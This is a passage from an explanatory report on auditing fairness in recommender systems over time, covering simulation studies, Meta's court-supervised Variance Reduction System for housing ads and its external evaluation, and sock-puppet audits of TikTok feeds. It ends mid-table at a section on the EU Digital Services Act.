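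A longer simulation gives mixed evidence on whether corrections last. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran eight personalised recommenders for 50 rounds on four datasets, with two methods for reducing popularity bias. On a large MovieLens dataset, the corrections kept working throughout, but only at high settings. On Epinions, a product review site with much sparser data, they sometimes had little effect. With one recommender, fairness between popular and unpopular items could get worse over time.

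In each round, every simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and usually gave it a rating close to 4 out of 5. MovieLens users started with an average of 96 ratings and Epinions users with 35. By the end, simulated choices made up about a third of the MovieLens data and almost 60% of the Epinions data. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

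### Whether simulated users change as real ones do

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, tested this directly with Last.fm records of 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 at the start. For each person, they fitted a model of how past listening affects the next choice, giving different weight to genres played often and genres played recently. They then simulated four and a half years of weekly recommendations, choices and retraining, and compared the results with the artists each person had actually discovered in that time.

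The table shows results for those who were 13 at the start. The match compares the simulated and real mixes of genres and would be 1 if they were identical.

| Four weeks ending | Match | Alternative music: simulated | Real | New artists: simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 0.684 | 21.1% | 17.1% | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Week 56 | 0.578 | 23.8% | 15.7% | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| Week 222 | 0.497 | 21.6% | 12.9% | 8.9 | 6.8 |

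The simulated teenagers kept their taste for alternative music while the real ones lost interest in it. Only 42 people in the sample were 13 at the start, but the match between simulated and real tastes declined by almost the same amount at every age.

Among real listeners, younger people moved further from their own early tastes than older people did, but the simulation largely did not reproduce this difference. A study that used such simulated users to test whether a recommender adapts to children's changing tastes as well as to adults' could therefore underestimate the gap between the two groups.

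Newer simulators based on language models don't automatically solve the problem. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PsyBer-Agent* that most of them imitate short-term responses well but miss fatigue, mood and changing preferences. Their own simulator gives each user three internal states that change over time, and it matched real records more closely than simulators that relied on prompts alone did.

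### What a convincing check would require

A researcher would need several years of records that identify the groups being compared. They would fit the simulator to the early records, then let it run freely through the later period. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes free running from step-by-step prediction in a benchmark built from 64,729 real shopping sessions. In one test, the simulator predicts each next action from what the real shopper had done up to that point. In the other, it continues from its own earlier actions, so its mistakes can build up.

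The researcher would also have to check the simulator's accuracy for each group separately. Suppose the real quality scores are 0.40 for men and 0.37 for women. A simulator that overestimates the men's score by 0.02 and the women's by 0.05 is fairly accurate on average, but it makes the gap disappear. For a study of retraining, the simulator should also reproduce how many people in each group leave and how much they find without recommendations.

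A stronger test of a simulator is whether it predicts the result of a real experiment in which the recommender changed, because old records can't show how people would react to a different recommender. Zhao and colleagues include such a test and compare behaviour within groups of shoppers. But they group shoppers by past activity, readiness to buy and range of interests, not by age or gender, and the shoppers whose visits they link over time average only about ten sessions each. A simulator could therefore do well on this benchmark and still mispredict a gap between men and women after a year.

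Live experiments have limits too, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) points to short observation periods and platform restrictions. A practical compromise would be to check a simulator against a short experiment and report how uncertain its longer forecasts are.

### Measures that follow a gap over time

Plotting PD*ₜ* every month can make a service look fairer when badly served people leave. Suppose men's lists score 0.5. Half the women get lists that score 0.5 and the other half get lists that score 0.3, so the gap is 0.1. If every woman in the second half leaves, the gap falls to zero, although nobody's recommendations have improved. To detect this, an operator has to follow the same people from the start and report how many have left.

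Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, measure how far each user's recorded tastes have moved from where they began:

drift = Σ *p*₀ × log(*p*₀/*pₜ*)

*p*₀ is a genre's share of the user's profile at the start, *pₜ* is its share in round *t*, and the sum covers all genres. If a profile starts as half drama and half action, its drift is 0.02 when drama has fallen to 40% and 0.09 when it has fallen to 30%. The measure compares every round with the first, so small changes in the same direction add up.

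Mansoury and colleagues ran three recommenders on MovieLens for 20 rounds. With all three, the profiles of women, who had supplied a quarter of the ratings, drifted significantly further than those of men, while the difference between the two groups' profiles shrank sharply. Comparing the groups at each round would show them becoming more alike, but not that women's profiles had changed more. The researchers stress that these are changes in what the system records, not necessarily in what people like. On a live service, the drift could also reflect a real change of taste, so it would be a reason to investigate, not proof of unfairness.

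Braun, Bhaumik and Dey, in *Metrics for Popularity Bias in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, propose a measure of whether a recommender pushes popular items on one group more than on another. An item's popularity is the share of users who have interacted with it. For each group, they calculate

*r* = (1 − average popularity of recommended items) / (1 − average popularity of items in users' profiles)

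A value of *r* below 1 means the recommendations are more popular than what the group's members usually choose. The gap between two groups is the difference between their values of *r*, divided by the average of those values. If both groups' profiles have an average popularity of 0.4, and the recommendations average 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for the other, the values of *r* are 1 and 0.67 and the gap is 0.40.

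Over 40 rounds on MovieLens, the gap between men and women grew to about 0.1 with two of the four recommenders, which a single check at launch would have missed. On data from the review site Yelp, the gap stayed low with all four. Braun and colleagues also compared how concentrated each group's choices were on a few items, and by this measure the two groups mostly became more alike on MovieLens. They therefore recommend using several measures together. This is sensible, but it also lets an operator choose afterwards to report only the measure that improved.

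The popularity measure also depends heavily on its baseline, the average popularity of the groups' profiles. In the example, recommendations 50% more popular than one group's profiles produce a gap of 0.40. If the baseline for both groups were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the same 50% excess would produce a gap of only 0.06. Profiles fill up with recommended items with each round, so part of any change in the measure may come from the changing baseline.

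## A legal limit measured over time: housing ads at Meta

An operator that designs its own fairness measure can also choose the baseline, but Meta had to agree on both with the US government for housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's advertising system is a recommender that picks which ads each person sees, so two people who both fit a landlord's criteria can have very different chances of learning about the same flat. In January 2023, Meta began correcting these differences while each ad was running, under limits that a federal court could enforce.

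### The settlement

The government sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The complaint covered both the options Meta gave advertisers for choosing an audience and ad delivery, meaning Meta's choice of who in that audience sees the ad. Meta's algorithms predicted which ads would be most relevant to each user, and the government alleged that this skewed the delivery of housing ads by sex and race, even within the audience the advertiser had chosen.

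In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but promised to build what became the Variance Reduction System. It also agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act, and to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on numerical targets. If the Justice Department had found the new system inadequate, it would have taken the case to court.

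They reached agreement, which extended the settlement to four years. It combined several periods of time:

| Period | What Meta or the court does |
|---|---|
| Previous 30 days | Meta counts the ads each person saw, to set a baseline |
| Each batch of impressions | Meta measures who has seen the ad so far and adjusts its bids |
| The ad's whole run | Meta adds up the impressions to get the ad's final variance |
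| Four months | Meta reports what share of ads finished within the limits |
| Four years | The court can enforce the settlement |

### The 30-day baseline

The eligible audience for an ad is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. A group's eligible ratio is its share of the eligible audience's ad impressions over those 30 days.

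Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men fit a landlord's targeting criteria. Over the last 30 days, the women saw an average of 60 ads each and the men 40. The women's eligible ratio is then 60%, although they are half of the audience. If Meta showed the landlord's ad once to each of the 2,000 people, women would account for 50% of the impressions, ten percentage points below the 60% baseline.

This weighting has a practical reason, since people who use Facebook more give Meta more chances to show them an ad. But it means the limit protects a group's share of attention on the platform rather than each person's chance of seeing a housing ad. People who rarely log in count very little, and those who saw no ads for a month are left out.

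The baseline is calculated over a sliding window, so it can change while an ad is running. Meta estimates it from daily samples of about 6,000 eligible users, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

### The variance formula

A group's delivery ratio is its share of the ad's own impressions. The settlement's "variance" compares the two ratios and has nothing to do with variance in statistics:

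variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum covers two groups for sex, and four for race. Here is an invented example for race:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 48% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 19% | 17% | 2 points |
| African American | 13% | 25% | 12 points |
| Other | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 percentage points. The formula halves this sum because every misplaced impression counts twice, once for the group that got too many and once for a group that got too few. The variance is therefore 12%, which means Meta would have to move 12 of every 100 impressions from African American users to the other groups to match the baseline.

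Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask about race, so it uses census data to estimate race from people's surnames and the racial make-up of the area where they live. It leaves people out of a calculation when it can't assign them to a group.

### Correcting an ad while it runs

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), who built the system at Meta, describe how it works in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. After every *k* impressions of an ad, the system updates its counts for each group and adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's race from the totals. Meta has not published the value of *k*.

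Whenever the ad could appear on someone's screen, it competes in an auction with other ads. Its score is

score = advertiser's bid × multiplier + quality

The multiplier is normally 1. Suppose a housing ad's bid is worth 2 points and its quality is worth 1, for a total score of 3, and a rival ad scores 3.5. A multiplier of 1.5 on the bid would raise the housing ad's score to 4, and it would win.

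To decide whether to raise the bid, a program uses a numerical summary of the user's activity and a record of which groups the ad has underserved so far. It isn't given the user's sex or race. It predicts whether showing the ad to this user would reduce the gap, with one controller making the prediction for sex and another for race. The program raises the bid only if both predict a reduction. Otherwise, one version leaves the bid unchanged and another lowers it.

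Like FairCo, Meta's system corrects a running total. FairCo's bonus grows with the shortfall, but Meta's controllers respond only to the direction of the gap, applying the same multiplier whether it is small or large. When the gap is small, the noise can make it unclear which side of the baseline an ad is on.

The correction also can't start until the first measurements are made. Suppose an ad gets 1,000 impressions and the baseline is half men and half women. If 65% of the first 300 impressions go to men, men must get about 44% of the remaining 700 for the totals to be equal. But the ad can meet the 10% variance limit even if men get about 58% of the remaining impressions, so it can favour men from start to finish. Even a full correction might come too late, since the first people to see an ad for a cheap flat have the best chance of renting it.

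### Meta's account of its aims

Meta says it wants the people who see an ad to resemble the people who were eligible to see it. Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, presents the system in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* as a way to distribute ads more equitably while protecting privacy. The settlement did not require Meta to extend the system to US employment and credit ads, but Meta did so in October 2023 and announced that housing and employment ads in Canada would follow that month.

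Timmaraju and colleagues defend the baseline by pointing out that the advertiser's criteria don't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms. Meta already bars housing advertisers from selecting people by age, gender or ZIP code. They argue that if the remaining criteria identify the people an advertiser can serve, equal delivery within that audience resembles equal opportunity. But the system corrects only differences that arise in delivery, not those that come from the advertiser's choice of audience. If a landlord advertises only around a mostly white suburb, the baseline will be mostly white, and the system will adjust delivery toward it.

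In a two-week live test, the version that could only raise bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. Simulations had overestimated these last two reductions, at 92% and 68%, partly because the simulator did not fully reproduce real auctions.

### How many ads had to pass

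The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance was no more than 5% or 10%, so some ads could exceed these limits. The targets rose in stages. For race, with a limit of 10% and ads with at least 300 impressions, the target was 69.7% by April 2023, 74.0% by August and 80.1% by December. The table shows the final targets and the coverage Guidehouse confirmed for May to August 2024.

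| Measure and limit | At least 300 impressions: target | Reached | More than 1,000 impressions: target | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The 300-impression threshold excludes ads whose results depend heavily on chance. If every impression were equally likely to go to a man or a woman, about 7% of ads with 300 impressions would still exceed the 5% limit. With 1,000 impressions, only about 0.1% would. A small landlord's ad may never reach the threshold, so it may never count, however skewed its audience.

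Meta calculates an ad's variance for compliance only after the ad has finished. In Alamdari and colleagues' terms, each ad has one checkpoint, at the end of its run. In 2023, Meta counted only ads that started and ended within the same four-month period, so it left out an ad that ran from late April to early May. From 2024, it counted every ad in the period when the ad ended.

The targets set no maximum variance for the ads that fail. Up to 19.9% of ads with at least 300 impressions can have a variance above 10% for race, and an ad that only white people saw would count the same as one with a variance of 11%.

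Ads that pass can also add up to a large disparity, because the formula doesn't account for which group each ad favours. Suppose the baseline is half men and half women, and every housing ad has a variance of 8% in favour of men. Every ad would meet the 10% limit, but men would get 58% of all housing impressions and women 42%. A measure of amortised fairness would detect this disparity because it adds up impressions across ads.

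### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the independent reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and paid its fees. The settlement let the reviewer ask for any information it considered necessary, and the court could settle disputes over access. If Meta missed its targets in one period, it had to explain why and propose a remedy. Missing them twice in a row would have opened a formal dispute procedure.

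Guidehouse received totals for each ad, broken down by group. It recalculated the variances and coverage and got exactly the same figures as Meta. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but not that the impression counts were right.

Guidehouse had no data on individual users from the reporting period, so it tested Meta's process on 10 million invented users and 10,000 invented ads. Meta assigns someone to a racial group only if the probability that they belong to it is at least 50%. When Guidehouse tested a 60% threshold with no added noise, coverage at the 10% limit rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, while coverage at the 5% limit fell from 54.1% to 52.2%. These changes of about two points matter because Meta's real margin above the target was only 3.7 points for race at the 10% limit.

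When Guidehouse also counted every ad with a doubtful sample or inconsistent impression totals as a failure, coverage for race at that limit fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. The results are therefore fairly robust to the problems Guidehouse could see, but it did not run its own ads or receive any information about what the system cost advertisers.

### Running the same ad twice

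Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying ads and running each one twice, once labelled as a housing ad and once without the label. Meta applies the system to anything an advertiser labels as housing, so comparing the two versions should show its effect. None of the ads offered housing, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules.

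The researchers used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected some of these to reach a skewed audience, based on past research or common stereotypes. Each version ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions on average. Testing all six ads for skew by sex and by race, with three audiences each time, gave 36 pairs.

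Each audience list had 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it reports which media market they live in. For the tests of race, the researchers took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others, so they could tell a viewer's race from the location of the impression.

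| Result | Without the housing label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Race: variance above 10% | 18 of 18 ads | 0 of 18 |
| Race: variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Sex: variance below 5% | 15 of 18 | Lower still in some cases |

The system clearly changed the racial makeup of the audience that saw the ads. There was little imbalance by sex to correct, so the test provides less evidence of how well the system handles it.

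Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the labelled ads. This is partly circular, because ads will usually be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 55% female, was close to the figures for the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists, 43% Black and 55% female. The ads without the label were also so far from these figures on race that a small error in the baseline wouldn't change the conclusion.

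The labels for employment and credit ads had a much weaker effect. The researchers tested them with the hair product ad on three audiences:

| Label | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

When the ad was labeled as employment or credit, variance stayed above 10%. Meta never had to meet the housing targets for employment and credit ads, and it has published no other targets for them. One ad can't show how the system treats these ads in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that a voluntary extension works as well as the legally required version.

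### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the housing label reduced reach (the number of different people who saw an ad) by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost per person reached by an average of 12.02%.

Advertisers pay for this without knowing it. Most set a budget and let Meta bid for them, and Meta doesn't tell them when the system changes a bid or what the change costs.

To keep the two versions of an ad from competing with each other, the tests ran them on separate audiences, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces the risk that this explains the result. The housing label might also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the system, and the comparison would include those effects. Since the ads ran for only a day, the results don't show whether the extra cost would be the same over several weeks.

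### One woman and a hundred men

The settlement measures impressions, as Brown's floor for political posts does, so Meta could meet the targets without informing more people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Both sexes get 100 impressions, so with an even baseline the variance is zero. If the formula used reach instead, men would make up 99% of the audience and the variance would be 49%.

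They recommend measuring reach for this reason. Repeated showings have some value, since a person may overlook an ad the first time, but showing it to the same woman a hundredth time doesn't help any other woman find a flat. Reach alone doesn't distinguish between seeing an ad once and seeing it five times, so a regulator could reasonably ask for both reach and total showings.

### Leaving out the largest campaigns

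Coverage gives an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest uncorrected. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used 32,867 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, as a stand-in for housing ads.

A coverage target of 81% allows 19% of ads to fail. These would account for about 19% of impressions if they were chosen at random, but 78.9% if they were the largest ads. The 61% target for the stricter limit on race allows 39% of ads to fail, and the largest 39% would account for 90.3% of impressions.

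This calculation shows what the terms permit and is not evidence that Meta did it. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300, so there is no sign that Meta neglected larger ads. But the category above 1,000 has no upper limit, so a failure among the very largest campaigns could be hidden in its overall figure.

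Imana and colleagues propose separate targets for ads of different sizes. They also suggest that the reviewer compare the sizes of the ads that pass and fail. Guidehouse already received impression totals for each ad, so it could have made that comparison without new data.

### Equality by levelling down

A system can also close a gap by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, showing it to 200 fewer men makes the numbers equal, but no more women see it. This is called levelling down, and the settlement's targets don't prevent it.

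Imana and colleagues compared reach with and without the system in the six pairs that used the hair product ad. In four of them, both groups had lower reach with the system. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach and the other had no corresponding gain. These are few cases from a single ad, but the changes in reach were more than a transfer from one group to another.

The settings in Meta's 2023 paper suggest a possible cause. Timmaraju and colleagues chose a multiplier for raising bids that would bring a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. Their multiplier for lowering bids would send the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. If the live system kept these settings, it was better at withholding an ad from an overserved group than at showing it to an underserved one. Neither paper tests this explanation.

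Imana and colleagues recommend requiring that a corrected ad get at least as many impressions as it would have had without the system. This would rule out reductions like the one in the example with 600 men, though Meta would have to estimate that baseline. They also suggest that Meta could share the cost by changing how it prices such ads.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues then tested a simpler way to balance an audience. They ran four copies of an ad for $5 each, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, instead of running one ad for $20 with Meta's system switched on. They made 36 such comparisons using the same six ads.

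In the vast majority of them, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more women and more men than Meta's system did for the same total spend, so the cost per person was also lower. This is good evidence that fairness can be achieved with less loss of reach than under Meta's system. Splitting the budget also avoids the delay at the start of an ad's run, because each group has its own budget from the first impression.

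But equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. If $10 buys 1,000 impressions among men and 800 among women, men get 56% of the impressions. If the baseline is an even split, the variance is 5.6%, which is within the 10% limit but above the 5% one. The researchers acknowledge this problem and don't present the method as a finished solution. They report its reach and cost, but not how often it would meet the settlement's targets.

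Advertisers couldn't easily use the method themselves, since Meta doesn't let them aim housing ads at one sex and they usually don't know users' race. Meta could apply it for them using the estimates it already makes. Covering two sexes and four racial groups would take eight separate budgets, or only $2.50 each for a $20 ad.

Imana and colleagues instead suggest letting users switch off Meta's relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, similarly recommends that platforms ask people which ads about economic opportunities they want to see. Someone looking for a flat could then say so, instead of depending on whether their past clicks resemble those of other renters.

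### After June 2026

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta's obligations to run the system and report on it were due to end the same day, as was the government's promise not to sue again over the same practices. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads, but the settlement sets no targets beyond that date.

There is no known announcement or news report about whether Meta has since kept, changed or switched off the system. In July 2026, the latest update on Meta's own page about the system was still from December 2023. The court's docket may contain more, such as an extension.

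Public reporting had become sparse before the deadline. A year after December 2024, the Justice Department's web page on the case listed no reviewer's report later than that month, although three more reporting periods had ended. Meta may have submitted reports that the department did not add to the page.

Outsiders could check whether the housing label still has an effect by repeating the paired-ad test, which requires only an ordinary advertiser's account. The original test used 36 pairs of ads with a budget of $20 per ad, or $1,440 in total.

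## Auditing from outside with automated accounts: TikTok

Anyone can buy an ad and learn roughly who saw it, which is how Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system. A video feed is harder to test from outside because each viewer sees only their own. Researchers therefore create automated accounts that imitate users, called sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them. Unlike the retraining simulations, these audits test the real recommender, although the viewers are still artificial.

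Several recent audits of this kind concern TikTok. Its main screen, the For You page, is a stream of videos that an algorithm picks for each viewer, partly from signals such as how long the viewer watches.

### Drift over 15 days

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used 68 accounts to measure personalisation drift, a gradual change in the mix of videos in a feed. They chose four divisive topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics) and one neutral topic, cooking.

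Each account began by searching for its assigned interest until it had watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos. Starting a day later, it browsed the For You page for about an hour a day. A language model classified each video's topic and stance from its description and audio transcript. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account moved on after a second or two. In tests, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time.

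| Accounts | Interests at the start | Videos they responded to | Viewing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Cooking and one side of a divisive topic | Both interests | 15 days from September 2025 |
| 32 | One side of a divisive topic | That interest and cooking | 15 days from September 2025 |
| 4 | Both sides of US politics | Both sides | 9 days in January 2026 |

When accounts started with interests in cooking and a divisive topic, videos matching those interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of these were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the divisive topic, but this hardly changed the feed.

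The accounts that started with only a divisive topic had very different feeds depending on the topic. There were eight accounts for each:

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days, all eight accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6 |
| US politics | 5,117 | 43 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds for the first three topics, although these accounts had never searched for cooking. In the political feeds, political videos outnumbered cooking videos throughout, but the share of relevant videos fell to about 20% near the end of days 3 and 6, apparently because TikTok was trying out other content. An auditor who checked only at those times would have concluded that the accounts' interests had little effect on their feeds.

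Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity can't fully explain the pattern, because the leading hashtags on vaccination and on US politics had been used a similar number of times. That comparison is weak, since a hashtag's total doesn't show how many recent videos TikTok had available to recommend. Searches about climate change often produced a message that the topic was unavailable, which is better evidence of a deliberate restriction.

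The audit also tested whether feeds drifted towards one side. Accounts that started with one side of US politics mostly saw that side, and their feeds did not drift. The four accounts that responded to both sides saw mostly left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is the difference between the two sides' shares, the left-leaning share rose from 85% to 90%. This change is small and comes from only four accounts over nine days, so political news could have caused it, as Pecher and colleagues acknowledge.

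### Copying an account's past

To find out what an action does to a feed, researchers need accounts that were alike before the action. Two accounts can follow the same script and still have different histories because TikTok showed them different videos. If one then skips cooking videos and the other marks them "Not Interested", any later difference between their feeds could come from their histories rather than the actions.

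Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this problem by cloning accounts. They recorded the messages in which TikTok's mobile app reported what an account had watched, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok's servers. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. The researchers could run several clones at the same time with different instructions. Because the clones had the same viewing history and faced the same outside events, only their later actions and chance could make their feeds differ.

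They checked the method by comparing an account that watched cooking videos with four clones and three accounts with no history. They requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any reaction to TikTok, because watching or skipping videos would have changed the feeds. The clones received far more cooking videos than the accounts with no history, and the researchers found no significant difference between the clones and the original. However, the check could have missed moderate differences. If cooking made up about 40% of the feed, a difference between two accounts would have to reach roughly 13 percentage points to be significant at the study's 99% level.

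The main experiment had three phases of 200 videos each:

1. An account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its feed.
2. Two clones skipped videos on the topic. Two others watched them and then marked them "Not Interested".
3. One clone from each pair went back to watching the topic, while the other continued as before.

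Kaplan and colleagues ran this five times for each topic. In the first phase, the topic made up 44.5% of the feed in the cooking and sports betting runs and 38% in the fitness runs. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and sports betting and fitness made up 1.5% each.

A separate test with cooking videos compared the two ways of rejecting a topic. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for clones that skipped it, and 4.75% for clones that used "Not Interested". The button is effective, but users have to open the "Share" menu or hold down on the video to find it.

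The next table shows how many runs had a significant difference. The researchers call it a relapse when a clone that resumed watching a topic was shown significantly more of it than the clone that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
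| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse may have happened because TikTok kept a record of the old interest or because the feed learned it again. To tell these apart, the experiment would have needed a new account that started watching the topic in the third phase. It's also debatable whether a feed should resist a relapse. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking would want the videos back, but someone trying to give up sports betting might watch one in a weak moment and not want more.

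### From a changed feed to an unfair one

Cloning can show that an action changed a feed, and the 15-day audit shows that feeds with different starting interests developed differently, but these results are not enough to show unfairness.

Auditing for fairness between groups requires comparable users from each group. An auditor could give accounts that declare different genders the same viewing history and the same instructions, then compare their feeds. This would detect unequal treatment of identical behaviour, but it would miss the kind of gap that Yoo and colleagues measured, in which a recommender gives one group worse recommendations because it has less data about that group's tastes.

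The difference between groups must also exceed the ordinary variation within them. Yan and Wu (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*. They trained 20 accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning and kept the 17 whose feeds matched the intended leaning. They then recorded the comments each account saw under 65 politically neutral videos. For each video, they compared the differences between opposite-leaning accounts with the differences between same-leaning accounts. All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but on about a quarter of the videos the order differed substantially between groups.

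A difference in the order of comments isn't unfair in itself, because different people may want different comments. To judge fairness, the auditor needs a standard of merit, such as relevance to the viewer. Suppose 90% of the political videos in a feed are left-leaning. That exposure is proportional to merit if left-leaning creators made 90% of the political videos the viewer would find relevant, but not if they made only half. An auditor can't use a sock-puppet account to find out which is true, because the account has no preferences except those in its script.

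An audit of fairness to providers also has to record whose videos appear. Pecher and colleagues left out creators' names to protect privacy, so their data can't show whether the cooking videos came from a handful of creators or from thousands. Even with names, their sample would be too small to measure how often most creators are recommended. The accounts saw about 80,000 different videos, so a creator who gets one in every 100,000 recommendations would appear less than once on average.

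### When every reaction changes the next video

A sock-puppet account influences the feed it is measuring. This feedback could explain part of cooking's dominance in the 15-day audit. Suppose a new feed contains 85 cooking videos and one climate video per 1,000. Pecher and colleagues' accounts would like all 86, so TikTok would receive 85 signals of interest in cooking for each one in climate change. It would then recommend more cooking videos, which the accounts would also like. These likes could outweigh the 25 climate videos from the initial search even if TikTok had no rule against climate content.

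The platform and its content also change during an audit. The accounts that followed both sides of US politics ran about four months after the others, so differences between these groups may reflect the news or an update to TikTok. Running accounts at the same time, as Kaplan and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer, but the result may still be out of date a few months later. Pecher and colleagues say measuring long-term drift would take months of observation. TikTok could change its algorithm more than once in that time.

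Scripted viewers are also much more consistent than people. They like every matching video, don't get bored and usually have only one or two interests. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts rejected a topic without taking up a new one, whereas a real viewer who tires of fitness videos might start watching comedy, which would push fitness out of the feed faster. Yan and Wu found in a pilot test that passively watching partisan videos didn't produce meaningful political personalisation, so they had their accounts search for partisan channels. They also excluded three accounts whose political leaning TikTok hadn't detected. Their results therefore apply only to people who actively look for political content and whose leaning TikTok has detected.

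### What 10,000 videos can show

Repeated recommendations also make an audit look more precise than it is. If an account happens to get many cooking videos on its first day, it will probably get many on later days too. Its 500th video therefore adds much less information than the first video of a new account. A standard formula adjusts for this:

effective number of observations = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

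Here *N* is the total number of videos, *m* is the number per account, and ρ is the correlation between two videos in the same account. Each video counts as a separate observation when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1 each account counts as only one observation, however many videos it is shown.

Suppose 20 accounts see 500 videos each and ρ is 0.05. The audit has 10,000 videos, but they carry only as much information as

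10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) = 10,000 / 25.95 ≈ 385

independent observations. If half the videos are on a given topic, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, not the 1 point that 10,000 independent videos would give.

More accounts help far more than longer sessions:

| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 385 |
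| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 398 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 743 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 |

With this correlation, an account can't count for more than 20 observations, however long its session. This makes it harder to study change over time, which requires long sessions as well as many accounts.

The same adjustment weakens some of the results on user controls. Kaplan and colleagues combined the videos from two accounts with the same instructions and treated them as 400 independent observations. If the correlation ρ were 0.05, they would be equivalent to only about 37 independent observations. The difference between watching cooking videos (30.5% of the feed) and marking them "Not Interested" (4.75%) would still be significant at the 99% level, but the differences between watching and skipping, and between skipping and "Not Interested", would not. The true correlation could be lower or higher,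 and researchers could estimate it by comparing accounts that followed the same instructions. The repeated runs with new accounts are therefore better evidence than the significance of any single run.

The formula also assumes that accounts are independent. In the 15-day audit, political videos surged at the same times in the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, which suggests that the same events caused both surges. If so, even 385 would be too high.

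### What the EU requires every year

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, with the strictest rules for services that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the duties of these services, which can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Auditors can draw on four sources of information under the Act:

| Source | Who provides it | How often |
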